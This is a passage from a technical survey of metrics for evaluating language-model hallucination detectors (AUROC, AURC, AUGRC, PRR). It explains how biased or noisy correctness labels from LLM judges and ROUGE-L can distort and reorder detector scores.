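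With Ministral 8B, for example, semantic entropy had almost the same AUROC on TriviaQA and BioASQ, 0.823 and 0.811, but its excess AURC was twice as high on BioASQ, 0.132 against 0.066. The model answered 71.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 50.3% of the BioASQ ones. Dividing each excess AURC by a random detector's excess AURC at the same accuracy reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.4. The two metrics can also disagree about which detector is better. On BioASQ, adding the probe lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114. With about 150 test questions, differences that small may be noise.

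When Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, they reported accuracy instead of risk. Their rejection accuracy at 80%, for example, is the accuracy on the 80% of questions scored as least suspect. The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) averages this accuracy over all coverages. It equals one minus AURC, so the AURAC for the ten answers is 0.813. Farquhar and colleagues note that AURAC is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's accuracy.

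The average can also hide that a different detector is better at some rejection rates. Farquhar and colleagues tested 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written. Semantic entropy had a higher AURAC than P(True), which asks the model whether a claim is true. But once the system rejected the most suspect 20% of claims, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rescales the area so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1:

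PRR = (A_detector − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random),

where each A is the area under a curve of average answer quality as the system rejects more answers. For the ten answers, (0.813 − 0.70) / (0.935 − 0.70) is about 0.48. A ranking worse than random gets a negative score. Quality can be a grade instead of a right-or-wrong label, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses this to evaluate detectors on translations and summaries.

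Bakman and colleagues chose PRR as their main metric because the rescaling makes it resilient to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. That seems broadly correct, although PRR still varies with the base rate, much less than precision does. Suppose the detector from the 10,000-answer example reports only whether it flags an answer, and the system breaks ties at random. Its PRR is 0.56 at a 50% base rate and 0.63 at both 5% and 1%, while its precision falls from 88% at a 50% base rate to 7% at 1%.

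A less visible choice is how much of the curve to include. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) uses only the first half, arguing that rejecting more than 50% of cases is impractical. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% rejection on one speech dataset and 30% on another, to match the share of hallucinations in each. The cut-off can change the score substantially. Averaging over the points in the ten-answer table gives a PRR of 0.45 with a cut-off at 50% rejection and 0.52 at 30%. At 10%, PRR is a perfect 1 because the first answer rejected happens to be wrong.

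### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out five requirements for a metric that averages over thresholds:

1. It should respond to both the model's accuracy and the quality of the detector's ranking.
2. Improving either of these while the other stays fixed should always improve the metric.
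3. Its measure of ranking quality should be as easy to interpret as AUROC, which counts pairs in the wrong order.
4. It should work with any kind of confidence score.
5. It should work with measures of error other than right or wrong.

AUROC fails the first two requirements because it ignores the model's accuracy, and it also fails the fifth. Traub and colleagues find that AURC fails the second and third because it puts too much weight on confident errors.

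AURC penalises high-confidence errors most because it averages selective risk over all coverages. If the system's most confident answer is wrong, that error counts towards the selective risk at every coverage, including those where the system shows only one or two answers and a single error is a large fraction of them. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the exact weights in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. The multiplier is 0.69 for an error of median confidence and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile.

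Two more rankings of ten answers show this effect. Detector A puts the three errors in first, ninth and tenth place, and detector B puts them in fifth, sixth and seventh. A orders more pairs correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.57. But A's AURC is 0.324, which is worse than both B's 0.197 and the 0.30 of a random ranking. Since the two have the same accuracy, A should have had the better AURC under the second requirement.

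Whether AURC is misleading here depends on how many questions the system will answer. At 40% coverage, A has one error in four answers and B has none. At 80%, A has one error in eight answers and B has three. AURC gives heavy weight to the first few answers, so it suits a deployer who expects to answer only the few questions that look safest, where confident errors are the ones that get through. It is a poor guide for a system that answers most questions.

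Traub and colleagues then compared 13 confidence scores on six real datasets, using both AURC and their own alternative, AUGRC. Switching between the two metrics changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. All six are image classification datasets, so the result doesn't show how often rankings of hallucination detectors would change. The weights, however, follow from arithmetic, so they apply to language models too.

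### AUGRC and the comparison of whole systems

AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, replaces selective risk with the share of all questions on which the system shows a wrong answer. Traub and colleagues call these errors silent failures. In the 10,000-answer example, selective risk is 149 out of 8,699, or 1.7%, and generalized risk is 149 out of 10,000, or 1.5%. Because the denominator stays fixed, an early error no longer produces a spike. AUGRC averages generalized risk over all coverages, so an error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts about twice as much as one at the median.

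The result can be written in terms of AUROC and accuracy (acc):

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

To see why, draw two answers at random, use the first one's score as the threshold, and ask how often the second is both wrong and less suspect than the first. The first is right and the second wrong with probability acc · (1 − acc), and in that case the detector ranks the second as less suspect with probability 1 − AUROC. Both are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and then the second is less suspect half the time. For the original ten answers, with an AUROC of 0.714, the total is 0.286 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.105.

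Now take two systems. One has an accuracy of 0.60 and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90:

AUGRC = 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.40 + ½ × 0.40² = 0.024 + 0.080 = 0.104.

The other has an accuracy of 0.95 and a much weaker detector, with an AUROC of 0.70:

AUGRC = 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.05² = 0.014 + 0.001 = 0.016.

Averaged over coverages, the more accurate system fails silently on 1.6% of questions, despite its weaker detector, and the less accurate system on 10.4%. Even a perfect detector would only bring the less accurate system down to 8%. At a single threshold, if scores are normally distributed as in the earlier example, the less accurate system has to refuse half of all questions to get its silent failures down to about 5%, the rate the more accurate system has with no detector. This comparison is fair only if both systems face the same questions, since a model can reach 95% accuracy just because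 its test is easy.

AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when the detectors being compared score the same model's answers. The model's accuracy is then fixed, and Jiang and colleagues point out that, by its formula, AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises, so the two metrics always rank the detectors in the same order. AUGRC is useful when the model changes as well. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which changes the model through training, reports both AUGRC and AURAC.

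The metrics compare as follows, with values for the original ten answers:

| Metric | Ten answers | Depends on accuracy and base rate? | Needs a chosen point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | No | No |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 25% | Yes | Yes, a coverage |
| Coverage at 15% risk | 70% | Yes | Yes, a risk limit |
| AURC | 0.187 | Yes | No |
| Excess AURC | 0.122 | Yes, despite its purpose | No |
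| AURAC | 0.813 | Yes | No |
| PRR, whole curve | 0.48 | Somewhat | No, but the cut-off matters |
| AUGRC | 0.105 | Yes | No |

### A filter for radiology answers

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy gained and the questions lost at particular thresholds. They put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, sampled 15 answers to each, had the same model group them, and rejected any question above an entropy threshold. A trained medical student checked the answers, and radiologists settled the uncertain cases.

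At the stricter of two thresholds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but the system answered only 334 of the 706 questions and withheld answers to the other 372 (53%). The accuracy figures imply that the filter withheld 262 of the 341 wrong answers and 110 of the 365 right ones. The 79 wrong answers it let through include errors that the model repeated consistently. In one case, GPT-4o misidentified a scan with zero entropy across its answers.

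GPT-4.1's accuracy was 54.8% before filtering, and the same threshold removed 29% of its questions. The paper gives its filtered accuracy as 63.8%, but the results for the two datasets imply 68.3%, which also matches the reported gain of 13.5 points. The threshold removed very different shares of questions for the two models, and Wienholt and colleagues advise calibrating it for each model and clinical use.

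Much of the improvement came from the filter changing the mix of questions. One of the two datasets has 125 questions in each of four categories: the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4o was right on 70% to 82% of questions in the first three categories but on only 13.6% of those about abnormalities. The filter kept 114 of the scan-type questions and 11 of the abnormality questions. Overall accuracy on this dataset rose from 59.0% to 79.0%. If accuracy within each category had stayed the same, the new mix of questions would still have raised overall accuracy to 72.6%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

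A rule that refused every question about abnormalities would have reached 74.1% accuracy on the 75% of questions it answered, compared with 79.0% on 61% for the entropy filter. The filter did find some errors within categories, but many of its refusals were of abnormality questions, which the model nearly always gets wrong. That is useful if a hospital's questions come in the same mix. For a radiologist who asks mainly about abnormalities, the system would refuse nine questions in ten and usually be wrong on the rest, with 4 of the 11 retained answers correct. Wienholt and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, not as a source of thresholds for clinical use.

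### What the curves take from the test data

A risk-coverage curve is more directly relevant to a deployer's decision than AUROC is, but it describes performance on the questions in the test set. Mixing easy and hard categories of questions can make the curve steep even if the detector is weak within each category. A deployer with a narrower range of questions needs a separate curve for those questions.

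The low-risk part of the curve is also estimated from very few errors. Suppose 75 answers in a calibration set pass a threshold and three of them are wrong. The measured risk is 4%, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. A developer who promised users an error rate below 5% on that evidence might well break the promise, even with no change in the questions. AURC has a similar weakness because it gives the most weight to the few most confident answers. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate of AURC is biased in small samples, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

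All these metrics also depend on the correctness labels. In one of Traub and colleagues' comparisons, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. A few confident failures out of 446 caused this, and their images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A judge that marks correct answers as wrong inflates selective risk, just as it inflates a measured base rate. If it marked 1% of the correct answers as wrong, the example detector's selective risk would rise from 1.7% to 2.7%.

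## How mistakes in the correctness labels change a detector's score

A judge that marks correct answers as wrong inflates selective risk. Its mistakes also change AUROC. Mistakes unrelated to the detector's score make the detector look worse than it is, while mistakes that correlate with the score can make it look better and put a weaker detector ahead of a stronger one.

### When label errors are independent of the detector

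Let A be the detector's true AUROC, α the share of answers labelled as hallucinations that are actually correct, and β the share of answers labelled as correct that are actually hallucinations. Suppose the label errors are independent of the detector, so that mislabelled correct answers have the same score distribution as other correct answers, and likewise for hallucinations.

The evaluation compares a labelled hallucination with a labelled correct answer and counts how often the first scores higher. There are four possibilities:

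| "Hallucination" is really | "Correct answer" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hallucination | correct | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| correct | correct | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| a hallucination | a hallucination | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| correct | a hallucination | αβ | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

observed AUROC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(A − ½).

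Label errors therefore multiply the detector's margin over chance by 1 − α − β. If the classes are balanced and each label has probability p of being flipped, α and β both equal p, and the formula becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives this balanced version. The general version follows from a result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019), a paper on training classifiers with incorrect labels.

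The factor is the same for every detector scored on the same labels, so a better detector still gets a higher expected score as long as α + β is below 1. Santilli and colleagues also conclude that the detectors keep their order. They call the observed AUROC "unbiased" in this case, but their derivation shows that it moves towards 0.5.

Label errors also shrink the gaps between detectors' scores, which makes it harder to tell which detector is better. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that the scores of good detectors fall the most. With balanced classes and 10% of labels flipped at random, a perfect detector scores 0.90, while one that guesses stays at 0.50. To avoid the problem, they built a benchmark of tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a program can check every part of the answer exactly.

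### Why rare hallucinations make it worse

Now suppose that a judge is wrong about 5% of correct answers and 5% of hallucinations. For 10,000 answers and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90, the results are:

| True base rate | Labelled hallucinations | Of these, really correct | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 0.86 |
| 20% | 2,300 | 400 (17%) | 0.83 |
| 5% | 950 | 475 (50%) | 0.70 |
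| 1% | 590 | 495 (84%) | 0.56 |

In the 5% row, the judge correctly identifies 475 of the 500 hallucinations but also marks 475 of the 9,500 correct answers as wrong. Half the answers labelled as hallucinations are therefore correct, and the apparent error rate is 9.5%, nearly double the true rate of 5%. A perfect detector would score only 0.75 on these labels.

At a fixed threshold, these label errors distort recall more than precision. The detector from the earlier examples catches 70% of hallucinations and flags 10% of correct answers. Against these labels, its recall appears to be 40% instead of 70%, because it rightly doesn't flag most of the correct answers that the judge marked as wrong. Its precision appears to be 29%, close to the true 27%.

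Almost all the drop in AUROC in the 5% row comes from correct answers marked as wrong. The observed AUROC would be about 0.71 if the judge made only that mistake, and would stay at 0.90 if it only missed hallucinations. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to predict its effect on the detector's score, particularly since *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) finds that some labelling methods mostly make false positives and others mostly false negatives.

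A 5% error rate is not unusually high. *HALP* (2026) tests probes on models that answer questions about images, and its GPT-4 judge's labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. According to the judge's labels, hallucination rates ranged from 5.85% to 46.9% across application domains. If the judge mislabelled 3% of correct answers and 3% of hallucinations, the true rate in the lowest domain would be only about 3%, and about half of the answers labelled as hallucinations there would be correct. In the domain with the highest rate, only about 3% of the answers labelled as hallucinations would be correct.

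Random label error can make a detector look much weaker on realistic traffic than on a balanced benchmark, even if its true AUROC is the same on both. A developer who sees a score fall from 0.86 to 0.70 might attribute the drop to the new questions when label error caused it.

### When the detector and the labels share a bias

Answer length can influence both the detector and the labels. Summed token log-probabilities and word overlap both tend to count against long answers.

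A hypothetical test set has 100 hallucinations and 100 correct answers, and half of each are long. The labelling method marks 30 of the 50 long correct answers as wrong and labels the rest of the test set correctly. Two detectors give yes-or-no outputs. The first uses only content and flags the same share of long and short answers, while the second also responds to length.

| | Answers | Labelled as hallucinations | Flagged by content detector | Flagged by length-sensitive detector |
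|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hallucinations | 50 | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| Short hallucinations | 50 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Long correct answers | 50 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Short correct answers | 50 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2. The content detector has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, so its true AUROC is 0.70. For the length-sensitive detector, these rates are 65% and 35%, so its true AUROC is 0.65.

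If each detector flags the mislabelled long answers at the same rate as the other long correct answers, the content detector flags 79 of the 130 labelled hallucinations and 21 of the 70 labelled correct answers, for an observed AUROC of 0.65. The length-sensitive detector flags 83 and 17, for an observed AUROC of 0.70, so the labelling errors reverse the detectors' ranking. A rule that flagged every long answer and ignored the content would have an observed AUROC of 0.66, higher than the content detector's, though its true AUROC is 0.50.

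Santilli and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that, among answers that are equally right or wrong, those given higher confidence by the detector are also more likely to be wrongly marked correct. Then every kind of pair in the first table is more likely to count in the detector's favour than it would be with independent errors. The opposite relation lowers the detector's score. Because the effect differs between detectors, it can change their ranking. Length is only one possible cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference.

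The proof shows that a bias in the detector's favour makes the observed AUROC higher than it would be with independent errors of the same size. This is slightly weaker than the stated conclusion that such a bias pushes the observed AUROC above the true one. In the example, independent errors would have lowered the length-sensitive detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.62, but the shared bias raised it to 0.70. A weaker bias might have left it at 0.63, which is below its true value but still gives it an unfair advantage over other detectors.

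Ielanskyi and colleagues also analyse label errors that depend on the answer. They split the observed AUROC into a part from correctly labelled answers and a part from mislabelled ones, and show that the distortion grows with the number of mislabelled answers and with the difference in how well the detector ranks the two groups. Their formula assumes that the detector ranks a pair with one wrong label at random. This assumption fails when the detector's score predicts the label errors. For the length-sensitive detector, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.66 instead of 0.70, because a mislabelled long answer ranks above an answer labelled correct 68% of the time.

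Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect reference test. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test misses half of all cases, and the new test's true sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 80%. Its measured sensitivity is also 80% if the two tests err independently, but 96% if they tend to miss the same patients. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference test's errors and the other's were not. A benchmark meets this condition when it uses labels biased by length to compare a length-sensitive detector with a length-neutral one.

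### A judge related to the model or the detector

An LLM judge depends less on length than word overlap does, but it may share other errors with the detector. Suppose a detector ranks 90% of hallucinations above every correct answer and the other 10% below every correct answer, so its AUROC is 0.90. The low-ranked hallucinations might be false facts that the model repeats in every sample. If the judge learned the same false facts and marks exactly those answers as correct, the observed AUROC rises to 1.

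In a balanced test set, a judge that misses a tenth of the hallucinations is wrong about 5% of all answers, the same error rate that lowered the score to 0.86 when the errors were random. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model as both judge and part of the detector could inflate the score, but they expect the effect to be limited because the judge is rarely wrong. That is less reassuring when hallucinations are rare, because at a 5% base rate a judge can be 99.5% accurate and still miss a tenth of them.

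*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that models share mistakes in this way. It used each judge model's own answers to grade other models. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Most evaluations of hallucination detectors show the judge a reference answer, which should prevent many of these errors but can't prevent all of them, since the judge still has to decide whether a differently worded answer matches it in meaning.

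The overlap is greatest when the detector is a prompted judge. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Its accuracy was 93% when measured against labels from an LLM judge, but 74% against human labels. A fine-tuned detector was almost as accurate against human labels, at 73%, but scored only 69% against the judge's labels.

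Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The average correlation was 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges. If two judges are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 45% of the time.

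Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. This makes the score less dependent on errors specific to one judge. But if random errors have pulled the individual scores towards 0.5, the average will also be too close to 0.5. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

### What a human-labelled subsample can correct

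Human labels on some of the answers show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. The simplest use is to correct the overall error rate. Let u be the share of correct answers that the judge marks as wrong, and v the share of hallucinations it misses. Then

true error rate = (observed error rate − u) / (1 − u − v).

For the 5% judge, this corrects the observed 9.5% to (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction for accuracy, with u and v estimated from human labels. When errors are rare, the result is sensitive to u. Estimating u as 4% instead of 5% would give an error rate of 6.0%, and estimating it as 6% would give 3.9%. Estimating u to within one percentage point requires human labels on about 1,800 correct answers.

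The same approach can correct AUROC if the errors are independent of the detector. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

true AUROC = ½ + (observed AUROC − ½) / (1 − α − β).

In the 5% row, the correction brings the observed AUROC of 0.70 back to 0.90. But if people check only 100 of the labelled hallucinations, α could plausibly be from 40% to 60%, and the corrected AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00. Checking 400 narrows the AUROC range to about 0.86 to 0.94. A developer can't take α from a balanced benchmark, because α depends on the base rate. For this judge, α is 5% at a 50% base rate and 84% at a 1% base rate.

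If the detector and the judge share errors, knowing α and β is not enough. The direct solution is to compute AUROC on the human-labelled answers alone, which must include enough hallucinations. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about ±0.04 with 100 hallucinations and at least as many correct answers. A random sample needs about 200 answers to include 100 hallucinations at a 50% base rate, 2,000 at 5% and 10,000 at 1%. A sample of 400 answers at a 5% base rate would include about 20 hallucinations, giving a margin of about ±0.09.

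In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a human check replaced 28 of 240 labels on HaluEval answers, which were not chosen at random. The corrected labels left one of the two judges tested with ten errors and the other with four. Both counts are too small for a stable AUROC.

It takes less work to have people check only the answers that the judge labelled as hallucinations, which are 950 of the 10,000 answers in the 5% row. Removing the 475 false labels among them brings the observed AUROC back to 0.90 if the judge's remaining misses are independent of the detector's scores. But this check can't find the 25 hallucinations that the judge missed, which are among the 9,050 answers labelled as correct. If the detector also ranked all 25 below every correct answer, its AUROC would appear to be about 0.95 instead of 0.90. A random check of 500 answers labelled as correct would find only one or two of the 25.

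Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge labels. To estimate an error rate, it takes the judge's rate on the large set and subtracts the average difference between judge and human labels on the small one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of this estimate. With m human labels and a very large set of judge labels, a judge that mislabels 5% of answers reduces the variance from 0.25/m to 0.05/m at a 50% base rate. At a 5% base rate, the variance is 0.048/m, no better than using the human labels alone.

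Giving the judge less weight reduces the variance of the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version with an adjustable weight, which stays unbiased at any fixed weight. At a 5% base rate, the best weight is about a half, which cuts the variance by about 45%. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would then take about 1,000 human labels instead of 1,800.

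All these corrections need accurate human labels for the same kind of answers as those in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets make corrected estimates unstable, and that a mismatch between calibration and test answers can add a bias that the paper's own diagnostics would not detect. Human labels also contain errors. In a study by Chen and colleagues, trained annotators checked answers against long documents. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. The study therefore collected up to six labels per sentence. Repeated labeling multiplies the annotation cost, and the sample must already be large because hallucinations are rare.

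## Experiments that re-scored the same detectors with different labels

Labels that share a bias with a detector can, in theory, make it score higher than a better detector. In 2025, three research groups tested whether this happens in practice. Each group kept the same answers and detector scores and recalculated AUROC under several labelling rules, so any difference in AUROC comes from the labels. This comparison can't show by itself which labels are right, so two of the groups also asked people to check some of the answers.

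### ROUGE-L on a correct but wordy answer

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". A model answers: "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The answer has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1:

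F1 = 2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) ≈ 0.15.

With the common cut-off of 0.3, this answer counts as a hallucination. An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so it passes only if it has five words or fewer. "It was written in 1813" scores 0.33 and passes, but "It was first published in 1813" scores 0.29 and fails. If the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes.

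Researchers still use this rule. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), which proposes a detector called PRO, counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 exceeds 0.3. PRO uses the probabilities of whole answers, so it may share ROUGE-L's bias against long answers. With Gemma-2B on TriviaQA, PRO's AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.668 for semantic entropy. PRO may be the better detector, but we can't tell from these labels. The paper also tests other cut-offs, but F1 favours short answers at any cut-off.

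### Replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge

For *The Illusion of Progress*, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, when the prompt contained no example answers:

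| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's internal activations are. Under ROUGE-L labels, every detector, including these three, did worse than counting the words in the answer. When the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L labels, semantic entropy moved from fifth place to first.

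The paper's headline figure is a drop of "up to 45.9%", for perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the fall of 0.268 divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%. But eight of the 36 combinations of detector, dataset and model, excluding answer length, had a higher AUROC under the judge's labels. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, for example, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

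Mistral's scores changed most because its answers were wordy. ROUGE-L counted only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge counted 39.0%, so at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were correct according to the judge. Every AUROC in the table is higher under ROUGE-L. If the judge is nearer the truth, labelling errors unrelated to the detectors' scores would have lowered the AUROCs, so the higher values suggest that ROUGE-L and the detectors share a bias. When the researchers added five examples of brief answers to the prompt, the share counted as correct rose to 20.9% under ROUGE-L and fell slightly to 35.8% under the judge. With these examples, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered Perplexity's AUROC from 0.804 to 0.632, a smaller fall than without them.

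Another possible problem is that perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L labels comes from treating low perplexity as the warning sign, the reverse of normal use. On Mistral's answers, perplexity falls as length increases (correlation −0.42), perhaps because long answers contain many predictable words. Since ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, perplexity used normally should score below 0.5 under its labels. No detector in the paper has an AUROC below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers picked whichever direction worked better for each set of labels.

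The researchers also had three people label each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. ROUGE-L and the judge each flagged 95.7% of the answers that people labeled as hallucinations. Of all the answers ROUGE-L flagged, 40.1% were hallucinations by the human labels, compared with 73.6% for the judge. The published rates match a sample of 70 hallucinations and 130 correct answers, in which ROUGE-L flagged 100 of the correct answers and the judge flagged 24.

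Neither error rate applies to ordinary answers, because the researchers chose cases where the two labels conflicted. The sample is better evidence about such conflicts, and by the same counts the judge was right in at least 79% of them.

### Seven labelling rules and 450 human ratings

Santilli and colleagues compared eight detection methods under seven labelling rules, using four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA) and four models with about 7 billion parameters. Some rules measure word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, while others compare numerical representations of the two. The rest use a language model, either a prompted Qwen2.5-72B or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another.

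Changing the labelling rule changed the detectors' ranking as well as their benchmark scores. Perplexity, probes and sequence probability (the product of an answer's token probabilities) moved the most. Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on the judge's labels and another on ROUGE-L labels, so the labelling rule can affect the scores a probe gives to answers as well as how those scores are evaluated.

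To find out which rules to trust, they drew 450 questions at random from three of the datasets and collected four human ratings of each answer. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human ratings. ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1 came next. It requires the answer to contain every word of the reference in order. Extra words don't lower recall, so the *Pride and Prejudice* answer passes, but so does an answer that lists several candidates if one of them is right. The ranking of the detectors was fairly stable across these three rules.

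The labels from the other rules depended heavily on the cut-off. The best cut-off differed between datasets, and a bad one could give nearly every answer the same label. A cut-off copied from earlier work may therefore not suit new questions or a wordier model.

This human check is more representative than the one in *The Illusion of Progress* because the sample was random, but it also has limits. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the judge. The raters decided whether an answer meant the same as the reference and were instructed not to use their own knowledge, so their ratings measure agreement with the reference, which is not always the same as truth.

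### Why answer length looks useful in one study and useless in another

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length, used as a detector, was competitive with real detectors under overlap labels but ranked last under the language-model judges. They attribute this to length bias in the overlap labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* concludes that answer length remains a strong baseline even when an LLM judge labels the answers. With example answers in the prompt and Mistral as the model, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across the three datasets, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Ielanskyi and colleagues, who averaged results over many judges, found that length was among the three best of 14 methods in 31% of their settings, more often than perplexity.

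The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. The average length of ten samples uses more information than the length of one answer. The length of a single answer had a mean AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral and 0.671 for Llama, and for Llama it beat only LogDet among the six detectors. A method that ranks last can also still have an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

The prompts probably matter as well. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves little room for length to vary with what the model has learned. In the other study, the prompt was to answer "as briefly as possible". A model may then give one word when it has learned the answer, but explain itself or decline to answer when it hasn't.

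Refusals account for some of the signal. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when given example answers, and the study counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is much longer than a one-word answer, so it is easy to detect by length. But Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and the length of its answers still had an AUROC of 0.729. The judge may also have been too strict with long answers. None of the three papers tests these explanations against one another. For now, length is best treated as a baseline for every evaluation, because a detector that can't beat it has not been shown to detect anything else.

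### Choosing labels to favour a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labelling rule after seeing the results. They evaluated 14 methods on question-answering datasets and counted how often each ranked in the top three. They did this first using the average over many LLM judges, then using whichever labelling rule favoured the method most.

| Method | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable rule |
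|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the likeliest answer | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 13% | 33% |

Only length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three in at least half the settings under the average over judges. Five methods did so under favourable labelling rules, and 13 of the 14 gained something. A researcher who tries several common rules and reports the best one could therefore make a mediocre method look like a leading one, though this doesn't show that anyone has chosen labels dishonestly.

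Researchers who use an LLM judge still have some of that freedom, because they choose the judge and its prompt. When Ielanskyi and colleagues varied the judge model, prompt and random sampling, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04. Two scores for the same detector, each from a single judge, could therefore differ by more than the gap between competing detectors. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

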